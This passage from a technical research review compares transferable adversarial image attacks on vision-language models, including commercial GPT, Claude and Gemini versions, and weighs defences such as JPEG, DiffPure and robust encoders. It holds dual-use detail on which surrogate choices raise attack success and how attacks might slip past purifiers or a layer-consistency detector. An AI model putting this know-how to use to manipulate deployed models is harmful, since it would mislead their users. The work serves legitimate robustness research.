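| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

The M-Attack column is not a fair comparison, because M-Attack used three CLIP encoders, while MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack also used DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore reran the older attacks with all five surrogates on the six open models. These are the averages:

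| Attack | Its own surrogates | PRAF-Attack's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 60.4% | 72.5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| MPCAttack | 79.9% | the same five |
| PRAF-Attack | 87.7% | the same five |

PRAF-Attack leads M-Attack by 31 points on these models, and its surrogates alone account for nearly 12 of those points. The rest come from inner layers, patches and the coarse-to-fine target together. PRAF-Attack leads MPCAttack, the best competing method with the same surrogates, by about 8 points.

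One of the added surrogates belongs to the InternVL family, as do two of the victims. This may have helped M-Attack on InternVL3-78B, where it gained 23 points with the extra surrogates, about twice its average gain, but on InternVL3.5-14B it gained under 8. Excluding both InternVL victims barely changes PRAF-Attack's lead over MPCAttack, which is still about 8 points on the other four.

On the commercial models, PRAF-Attack also leads MPCAttack by about 8 points on average, but the lead ranges from 22.5 points on GPT-5.4 to 2.1 on Claude 4.6, which is small enough to be chance. In the ablation, removing layer selection lowered PRAF-Attack's score most on GPT-5.4, to 36%, about the same as MPCAttack's 38.3%.

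The number of surrogate models can affect success against commercial models more than any change of objective in these studies did. Yuan and colleagues reran several attacks with a single CLIP ViT-B/16 instead of three CLIP encoders. Average success across GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model fell from 33% to under 2% for M-Attack, and from 57% to 14% for their own FRA-Attack.

Using several surrogates already averages out some of each encoder's quirks, which leaves less for inner layers to correct. This may partly explain why inner layers added 30 points on LLaVA in SGHA-Attack's tests but only 4 on LLaVA-1.6 in PRAF-Attack's. However, the two studies also differ in budget and in how much room there was for improvement. Running the same layer loss with one, three and five surrogates would test the explanation.

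### FRA-Attack does well without inner layers

FRA-Attack does not use a loss on intermediate layers. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 image pairs against 15 victim models, three of which were commercial models rerun with their reasoning mode on. The averages for each group are below.

| Victims | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | 34.7% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
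| Three of them, with reasoning | 31.8% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Six open models | 44.9% | 60.6% | 66.6% |

Reasoning made little difference to FRA-Attack's success rate, which went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's visual perception, so longer reasoning about the corrupted image doesn't help.

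These results are strong evidence against the idea that transfer between different encoders requires matching at depth. All three surrogates were CLIP models, but the open victims included models built on AIMv2 and SigLIP encoders, which other groups trained separately. FRA-Attack reached 87.1% on GLM-4.6V and 80.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it beat M-Attack-V2 on every victim except Gemma 3.

The published figures for FRA-Attack and PRAF-Attack are not a reliable way to rank them because their setups differ. PRAF-Attack used five surrogates and FRA-Attack three, and a change of that kind raised M-Attack's score by 12 points on the open models. FRA-Attack also uses momentum, while PRAF-Attack's published update does not. PRAF-Attack's higher score on GPT-5.4, 60.8% against 44.5%, seems to favour inner layers, but the order is reversed on Claude. FRA-Attack scored 76.8% on Opus 4.6 and 72.9% on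 Sonnet 4.6, while PRAF-Attack scored 69.2% on a model listed only as Claude 4.6.

The tests differ too. Yuan and colleagues asked the victims to describe the image, whereas Wang, Ma and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words. Yuan and colleagues also switched off a feature of M-Attack-V2 that retrieves extra images similar to the target, so that every attack had a single target image. Neither difference seems to have mattered much on GPT-5.4, where M-Attack-V2 scored 37.9% in one study and 36.9% in the other. The two attacks are hard to compare mainly because of differences in what went into them.

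### The same surrogates and only the last layer

IAU-FOA is a closer match for PRAF-Attack because it uses the same five surrogates, budget and number of steps. Jia, Qin and colleagues say they also gave their baselines those surrogates, but some of the scores make that doubtful. They report 44.0% for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B, while Wang, Ma and colleagues found 43.1% with M-Attack's own surrogates and 66.1% with all five. MPCAttack is a safer baseline because it normally uses those five surrogates.

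Both papers test MPCAttack on the same four victims, so each attack's lead over it offers a rough comparison:

| Victim | PRAF-Attack | Lead over MPCAttack | IAU-FOA | Lead over MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.0% | 9.5 points | 82.1% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.9% | 11.9 points | 82.3% | 10.9 points |
| InternVL3-78B | 86.1% | 8.1 points | 87.1% | 9.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 22.5 points | 67.2% | 28.2 points |

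IAU-FOA has the larger lead on three of the four and does especially well on GPT-5.4, the victim model on which PRAF-Attack seemed to benefit most from inner layers. An attack can evidently transfer this well without using inner layers.

Inner layers may still be useful. IAU-FOA computes gradients for five versions of the image at each step, varying the brightness and colour. Without these variations, its average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. PRAF-Attack has nothing similar, so inner layers may provide some of the same benefit with less computation, or they may add to it. Giving IAU-FOA an inner-layer loss, or PRAF-Attack the brightness and colour changes, would help test which explanation is right.

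Jia, Qin and colleagues also tested newer commercial models in August 2026, with 1,000 pairs each. IAU-FOA succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on three GPT-5.6 models, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across the five models, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack. Newer models therefore remain vulnerable to transfer, but all three attacks tested match only the last layer. The researchers cite PRAF-Attack for their choice of surrogates but do not include it as a baseline, so the results don't show whether inner layers still help on these models.

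### How strict is the threshold?

Most of these figures count a similarity score above 0.5 as success, and PRAF-Attack's results on GPT-5.4 show how much depends on that choice.

| Threshold | PRAF-Attack | MPCAttack | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 38.3% | 22.5 points | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 40.8% | 19.6% | 21.2 points | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 13.9% | 17.9 points | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 17.7% | 6.9% | 10.8 points | 2.6 |
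| 0.9 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.1 points | 3.3 |

PRAF-Attack's success rate falls by a third when the similarity threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and is close to zero at 0.9. Its average similarity on GPT-5.4 is 0.49, so the usual threshold is near the middle of the scores, where a small change in the threshold changes many outcomes. At 0.5, GPT-5.4 usually names the target's main subject, but the judge rarely considers its description nearly identical to the target's.

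Wang, Ma and colleagues write that PRAF-Attack's advantage becomes "more pronounced under stricter thresholds". On GPT-5.4, the ratio between the two attacks' success rates grows as the threshold rises, but the difference shrinks at every step. On GPT-4o, the difference grows from 4.6 points at 0.5 to 16.0 at 0.8, then falls to 9.6 at 0.9. Both attacks succeed so often on GPT-4o at 0.5 that the low threshold hides much of the gap between them. PRAF-Attack leads at all five thresholds on every victim model, so the choice of threshold affects only the size of its advantage.

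The comparison with FRA-Attack depends more on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack's apparent lead is 16 points at 0.5 and 5 points at 0.7, but at 0.9 it scores slightly below FRA-Attack's 3.8%. Differences in how the two studies asked for descriptions could easily affect results at the stricter thresholds, where wording matters more.

A high score can also be unrelated to the attack. Yuan and colleagues ran AttackVLM on 100 pairs, and at a threshold of 0.5 its success rate was at most 1% on every open victim model except Gemma 3, where it was 16%. At 0.9 it scored 10% on Gemma 3, about the same as FRA-Attack's 9.5%. An attack that almost always fails on the other open models is unlikely to produce near-identical descriptions on one model. Gemma 3 may have given the same stock answer for both images, or described very different images in similar terms. Scoring the unaltered source images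 the same way would show how many of these successes occur without an attack.

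## Evidence under preprocessing and purification

Services often resize or compress an image before a model processes it, and a defender can clean images to remove perturbations. The papers on SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack both report that their adversarial examples survive such treatment better than those of rival attacks, and both attribute this to the deep features that the attacks match. The first claim mostly holds if survival means having the highest success rate afterward, but the evidence for the second is weak.

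### How the four defences work

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack against four defences, all of which alter the image before the victim model receives it.

Bit reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 levels, 17 steps apart, and each value moves to the nearest level. A change of 8 steps can then vanish, since 100 and 108 both become 102, or grow to 17 steps, since 107 becomes 102 and 115 becomes 119. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, 8 in 17 such changes grow and the rest vanish, so bit reduction makes the perturbation coarser but leaves the average change at 8 steps.

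JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. At quality 75, the setting used here, the standard steps for brightness range from about 5 for some coarse patterns to about 60 for some fine ones. A random perturbation of 8 brightness levels up or down per pixel gives each pattern a strength of about 8. This is enough to change many of the coarse patterns after rounding, but a fine pattern of that strength usually rounds to zero.

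ComDefend uses two small neural networks. One compresses the image into a code with about half as many bits, and the other rebuilds the image from the code. The code can't hold all the information in the image, so the compression is meant to keep the picture's structure and discard the perturbation.

DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise step by step. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $z$:

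$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z.$$

The smaller $\alpha_t$ is, the more noise the mixture contains. The generator then removes the noise and fills in details plausible in a natural image. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the picture.

DiffPure should remove fine perturbations more easily than broad ones. The best linear denoiser, a simpler tool, keeps a share $S/(S+N)$ of each wave pattern, where $S$ is the pattern's typical power in natural images and $N$ is the power of the noise. Natural images vary mostly over broad areas, so $S$ is larger for broad patterns. For a broad pattern with $S=100N$, the denoiser keeps 99% of a perturbation, and for a fine pattern with $S=N/100$ it keeps 1%. DiffPure's diffusion model isn't linear, but it also has to separate the image from noise.

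### How much of SGHA-Attack survives

The table gives SGHA-Attack's targeted success rates on 1,000 images per model, at a budget of 8/255.

| Victim | No defence | 4-bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.7% | 74.4% | 25.1% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
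| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Bit reduction weakens the attack least, as the arithmetic suggests, and DiffPure weakens it most. Even JPEG compression stops most of the attack on every model except UniDiffuser. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 again give nearly the same numbers, but they share an encoder, so they count more as one result than as three.

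SGHA-Attack has the highest targeted success rate in all 24 combinations of victim and defence, but Chain of Attack (COA), the method of Xie and colleagues, has a higher fooling rate in 15 of them, including all six under DiffPure. On UniDiffuser under DiffPure, for example, COA fools the model on 83.4% of images and SGHA-Attack on 70.1%.

Some of those errors may come from the defence. A purifier can blur or redraw part of a picture, and the victim model may then misdescribe it even without an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues do not report fooling rates for clean images put through the same defences, so it is hard to tell how much of COA's lead is due to the attack.

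The defences are also better at removing the target meaning than at restoring the original one. Without a defence, 95% of the SGHA-Attack images that fool BLIP-2 also produce the target meaning. That share falls to 49% under JPEG and 43% under DiffPure, so more than half of the images that still fool the model do not produce the target meaning.

### A higher rate left over is not greater resistance

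An attack that starts out stronger can have more success left after cleaning even if cleaning hurts it just as much. If one attack falls from 90% to 45% and another from 50% to 25%, both have lost half their success. Retention, the success rate under a defence divided by the rate without it, corrects for the starting point. These are the retention figures for targeted success:

| Victim | SGHA, JPEG | AttackVLM, JPEG | COA, JPEG | SGHA, DiffPure | AttackVLM, DiffPure | COA, DiffPure |
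|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 86% | 71% | 78% | 30% | 18% | 28% |
| BLIP-2 | 29% | 15% | 19% | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 19% | 9% | 12% | 4% | 25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 22% | 22% | 16% | 5% | 5% | 31% |

SGHA-Attack keeps a clearly larger share of its original success rate than AttackVLM (the version that matches a target image) on the first three victims, but the two keep the same share on LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-NeXT matters most because it is the only victim whose encoder probably differs from the surrogate's. SGHA-Attack's large lead there under JPEG, 15.8% to 3.5%, comes entirely from its higher success rate before compression.

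Retention also has a problem, which is that it tends to be higher for attacks that overshoot the success threshold, however their perturbations are built. Suppose an example succeeds when its similarity to the target is above 0.5, and cleaning lowers every similarity by 0.3. An attack whose four examples score 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 goes from four successes to two, a retention of 50%. An attack whose examples score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 goes from three to none, a retention of 0%.

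SGHA-Attack may retain more of its success on BLIP-2 only because its examples were further past the threshold for success before the defence was applied. A fairer test would lower SGHA-Attack's perturbation budget until its undefended success rate matched AttackVLM's, then apply the defences to both.

### PRAF-Attack and a rival with the same surrogates

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested PRAF-Attack against JPEG and DiffPure on four open models, but they do not state the settings of either defence. The averages can be compared with those for MPCAttack, which uses the same five surrogates but matches only the last layer.

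| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Kept | DiffPure | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 82% | 14.5% | 57% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 67% | 13.8% | 23% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 69% | 16.9% | 26% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 75% | 34.5% | 44% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 83% | 37.9% | 46% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 79% | 42.7% | 48% |

PRAF-Attack has the highest success rate in every column, though MPCAttack ties it at 68.1% on MiniCPM-o-4.5 under JPEG. MPCAttack keeps a larger share of its undefended success rate under JPEG on all four models, and PRAF-Attack's lead shrinks from 6.8 points without a defence to 2.3. Under DiffPure, PRAF-Attack keeps a slightly larger share on average, mostly because of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it keeps 43% and MPCAttack keeps 36%. MPCAttack keeps very slightly more on MiniCPM-o-4.5 and LLaVA-1.6.

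Wang, Ma and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack shows "remarkable resilience" under DiffPure while the baselines collapse. M-Attack and FOA-Attack do collapse, but M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack do not, even though they also match only the last layer. M-Attack-V2 keeps nearly twice the share of its attack success that M-Attack does, perhaps because its gradients are less noisy.

Differences in perturbation size complicate the comparison. All these attacks except AdvDiffVLM, which redraws the image with a diffusion model, have the same limit per pixel, but they need not use all of it. The paper's image-quality figures imply a typical pixel change of about 9.4 steps for M-Attack, 10.0 for PRAF-Attack, 11.2 for M-Attack-V2 and 12.0 for MPCAttack. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, the two last-layer attacks with the best retention, therefore also make the largest changes. PRAF-Attack matches their retention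 with a smaller change, which is the best evidence in the paper that something in its design helps against DiffPure.

The inner layers may not explain PRAF-Attack's results under preprocessing and purification. The method also begins with a coarse version of the target image, which could easily favour coarse perturbations. The ablation that removes one component at a time covers only undefended models, so it can't separate the effect of the inner layers from that of the coarse target.

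AdvDiffVLM shows that retention is a poor measure of an attack's danger. It keeps 57% of its success rate under DiffPure, the largest share of any attack, perhaps because a diffusion model is less likely to remove changes that a diffusion model made. But its initial success rate is so low that only 14.5% of its examples still work after purification.

### Do deep features form a robust structure?

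Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute SGHA-Attack's results to a "robust semantic skeleton", and say COA relies on high-frequency noise that purification easily smooths out. Wang, Ma and colleagues use almost the same phrase for PRAF-Attack, and write that its structural semantics operate at the feature level "rather than superficial pixel frequencies".

The contrast between features and pixel frequencies is misleading, because a defence such as JPEG acts on the pixels before the victim computes any features. The attack alters the victim's deep features through a pattern of pixel changes, and its effect on those features can survive only if enough of the pattern does. A weaker form of the explanation could still be right if matching deep features leads the attack to coarser patterns, or to patterns that still work when part of them is missing.

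Neither group measured this. They don't report the frequency spectrum of the perturbations or compare the cleaned images' features with the target's. Wang, Luo and colleagues report CLIP scores under each defence, but these compare the victim's caption with the target caption, so they are another measure of attack success. The energy maps by Yuan and colleagues show the surrogate's patch features, not the pixels.

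Under DiffPure, COA keeps twice as large a share of its targeted success as SGHA-Attack on LLaVA, and about six times as large a share on LLaVA-NeXT. This fits the explanation poorly, because COA should be the first to fail under purification if its noise is easy to smooth out. The counts on LLaVA-NeXT are small (COA falls from 106 images to 33), but the surviving share is still far too large for such noise.

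The victim and surrogate also matter more than the objective. Under JPEG, SGHA-Attack keeps 86% of its success on UniDiffuser but only 29% on BLIP-2. AttackVLM, which has no inner-layer loss term, keeps 71% and 15%. The likely reason is patch size. UniDiffuser's encoder uses 32-pixel patches and BLIP-2's uses 14-pixel patches, and each surrogate's patches were probably close in size to its victim's. Li and colleagues found that surrogates with small patches produce finely detailed perturbations, which JPEG removes first. If patch size is the reason, choosing a surrogate with larger patches improves survival under JPEG more than adding inner layers does.

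Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack on three commercial models with 100 image pairs, applying JPEG compression at quality 75, a light Gaussian blur, or a crop that keeps the central 90% of the image. Its average success rate was 60% without a defence, 61% under JPEG, 68% under cropping and 18% under blur. The blur result is unexpectedly low, because FRA-Attack's gradient filter is meant to produce coarse perturbations, which should hold up under both JPEG and blur.

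The blur was very light. It preserves 57% of the strength of one-pixel-wide stripes, 33% of a one-pixel checkerboard, and 94% of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. Yet it reduced FRA-Attack's success more than halving the perturbation budget to 8/255, which left an average success rate of 28%. The comparison is rough because the attack at 8/255 was optimised for that budget, but FRA-Attack seems to depend heavily on the finest detail in its perturbation, despite its filter. M-Attack-V2, which has no such filter, kept a similar share of its success under the blur (about 26%, against 30% for FRA-Attack).

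JPEG also targets fine detail, so it is puzzling that it made no difference to either attack. JPEG rounds away faint patterns mainly in smooth areas. In textured areas the image's own patterns are strong, and a small addition can still change the rounded values, much as in bit reduction, so the perturbations may survive there. Comparing the perturbation's spectrum before and after each defence would help settle this, and would take minutes for anyone with the images.

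Testing the versions in SGHA-Attack's ablation against the defences would check the semantic explanation directly. If matching inner layers makes the perturbation more robust, the version with reference images at both inner and last layers should keep more of its success rate than the version with references only at the last layer, provided the two succeed equally often without defences. After cleaning, its images' features at the matched layers should also stay closer to the target's.

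### The classifier benchmark's defended models

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues is a useful check because it tests many attacks against the same defences. Its untargeted attacks test whether manipulating intermediate features helps under purification in general. HGD is a denoiser whose training objective compares a classifier's deep features for clean and denoised images, instead of comparing their pixels.

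| Attack | Seven undefended victims | HGD | DiffPure | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ordinary loss | 34.3% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| ILA | 38.1% | 16.2% | 11.3% | 40.0% |
| FIA | 39.4% | 19.2% | 12.1% | 41.1% |
| BFA | 80.7% | 78.0% | 26.0% | 44.6% |
| TIM (no feature loss) | 31.1% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| PGN (no feature loss) | 75.7% | 75.2% | 44.5% | 49.0% |
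| OPS (no feature loss) | 96.5% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

Under DiffPure, ILA and FIA lose their small lead over the momentum attack. BFA, one of the best feature methods, beats PGN by 5 points on undefended models but trails it by more than 18 under DiffPure. PGN seeks a flat optimum, which is close to what an attack needs to survive a defence. These results provide no evidence that targeting intermediate layers makes an attack more resistant to purification.

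TIM provides the clearest support for a frequency-based explanation. It resembles the momentum attack, except that it smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel before each step, which favours coarse perturbations. It transfers slightly worse than the momentum attack to undefended models but succeeds more than twice as often under DiffPure. PI-FGSM, which spreads part of each pixel's change over its neighbours, also does well under DiffPure, with a 38.3% success rate. Smoothing alone can evidently make an attack on the ordinary output loss much more resistant to purification.

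These success rates also include any errors that the purifier causes. The weakest attacks succeed about 9% of the time under DiffPure, so perhaps most of FIA's 12% comes from purifier errors.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

All the defended results so far come from fixed tests, in which the attacker computes the perturbation without considering the defence, and the defence is then applied to the finished image. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and computes gradients through it. Fixed tests are a reasonable way to check whether SGHA-Attack's examples survive JPEG, but a poor way to measure how much protection a defence gives, because a real attacker may adapt.

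In the original DiffPure paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, fixed attacks did much worse against DiffPure than adaptive ones, although the same fixed attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports a more recent fixed test, with adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50. After its purifier, EditorClean, had processed the images, the classifier correctly classified 65.6% of the adversarial ones and 69.0% of the clean ones. That small gap is little evidence of how EditorClean would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

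Adaptive tests of DiffPure are difficult because purification takes dozens of passes through a large network, and storing everything needed for an exact gradient can exceed the available memory (*ADBM*, 2024). Purification is also random, so the gradient differs from run to run. Early evaluations approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which can make a defence look more robust than it is, according to *NADD* (2026).

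Later evaluations mostly lowered the estimates:

- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined how researchers had been testing these defences and proposed a more reliable procedure.
- *DiffAttack* (2023) tested diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on adversarial images was 70.64% under the adaptive attack from the DiffPure paper and 46.88% under DiffAttack. Older purifiers that do not use diffusion had reached about 65%, so diffusion purification lost its apparent lead, though the older methods did not face DiffAttack.
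- *ADBM* still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient in 2024, and built another attack.
- *TARO* (2026) tested a DiffPure variant against DiffBreak, an adaptive attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes low-frequency changes. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, in three trials of 64 images each.

DiffBreak uses a measure of how similar two images look to a person instead of a fixed limit per pixel, so the 0.0% is not directly comparable with results at 8/255, though it is still relevant to the semantic explanation. *TARO* attributes the result to perturbations that stay close to the statistics of natural images, which are hard for diffusion denoisers to remove. This agrees with the denoiser arithmetic and with TIM's results, and none of it requires a loss on inner layers.

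DiffPure cuts SGHA-Attack's targeted success on LLaVA-NeXT from 73.4% to 3.8%, but this is therefore probably close to the best case for the defender. Neither the SGHA-Attack paper nor the PRAF-Attack paper includes an adaptive version of its attack, so it is unknown how well one would do.

### What purification costs

Purification also damages unattacked images. An unprotected ResNet-50 typically classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so EditorClean's 69.0% on unattacked images suggests a loss of several percentage points, although its test used a sample. A vision-language model may lose more, because a purifier that keeps a dog recognisable can still garble small text or a distant face. The attack papers don't report how well models answer ordinary questions about purified images, which a service would need to know before adopting the defence.

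DiffPure is also slow, which *ADBM* describes as a serious obstacle to practical use. *NADD* notes that the denoising can take several hundred steps. A service would have to run them for every image, while JPEG compression takes almost no time and already removes most of SGHA-Attack's success on BLIP-2.

Testing takes even more compute. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows the now common practice of using 200 attack steps, with 20 random purification runs per step to average out the noise. That makes 4,000 purifications per image, or 200,000 passes through the network if each purification needs 50. *NADD* accordingly reports robust accuracy on 512 images. Repeating this for a large vision-language model and a thousand images would take a great deal of compute, which probably helps explain why the attack papers use fixed tests.

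### Making the encoder itself robust

A defender can also change the encoder through adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. In the classifier benchmark, this narrowed the differences between attacks more than any purifier did. BFA beats plain I-FGSM by 61 points on undefended models but by only 5 on the adversarially trained one. Even the weakest attacks score about 39% against that model, so most of that 39% is probably the model's ordinary error rate. If so, the protection comes with a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

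FARE (2024), by Schlarmann and colleagues, applies the idea to CLIP without using any labels. It starts from the original encoder $\phi_0$ and trains a new encoder $\phi$ to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_x\ \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

FARE's new encoder is similar enough to the old one to replace it in LLaVA without retraining the language model. FARE's standard versions train with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below the 8/255 and 16/255 that SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack use, so their protection against these attacks could be much weaker than the original results suggest.

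CLIPure (2025) purifies an image's final embedding, without changing the encoder, by moving it towards embeddings that are more likely for natural images. One version estimates likelihood with a diffusion model. Another, which needs less computation, uses the embedding's similarity to the embedding of a nearly empty caption. Purifying one vector is far faster than purifying pixels. But the method is for classification with CLIP. Correcting the final embedding would not change the patch tokens that LLaVA's language model receives, so CLIPure would have to be adapted to patch tokens before it could protect a model like LLaVA.

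Both methods came out before SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack, so their original evaluations could not include these attacks. The two attack papers test only defences that process the input, not robust encoders. Wang, Luo and colleagues end by calling for defences that protect "internal feature hierarchies" but do not propose or test one.

The most direct such defence would extend FARE's loss to several layers, so that patch tokens as well as the final embedding stay near their clean values. HGD, an older defence, also uses a model's deep features in training, but its benchmark results are discouraging. It roughly halves the success rate of the momentum attack, but even in a fixed test BFA still succeeds 78.0% of the time, hardly less than on undefended models.

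Multi-layer alignment could also make adversarial images harder to detect. One way to detect them is to check whether a model's early and late layers represent the same content. This should work fairly well against an attack on the output, which Inkawhich and colleagues found disturbs mainly the last few layers of the surrogate. Multi-layer alignment pulls the middle and late layers towards the same target, so it would remove part of the disagreement that this check measures. A defender who relied on it might catch AttackVLM's images but miss SGHA-Attack's, even where both attacks produce the same caption.
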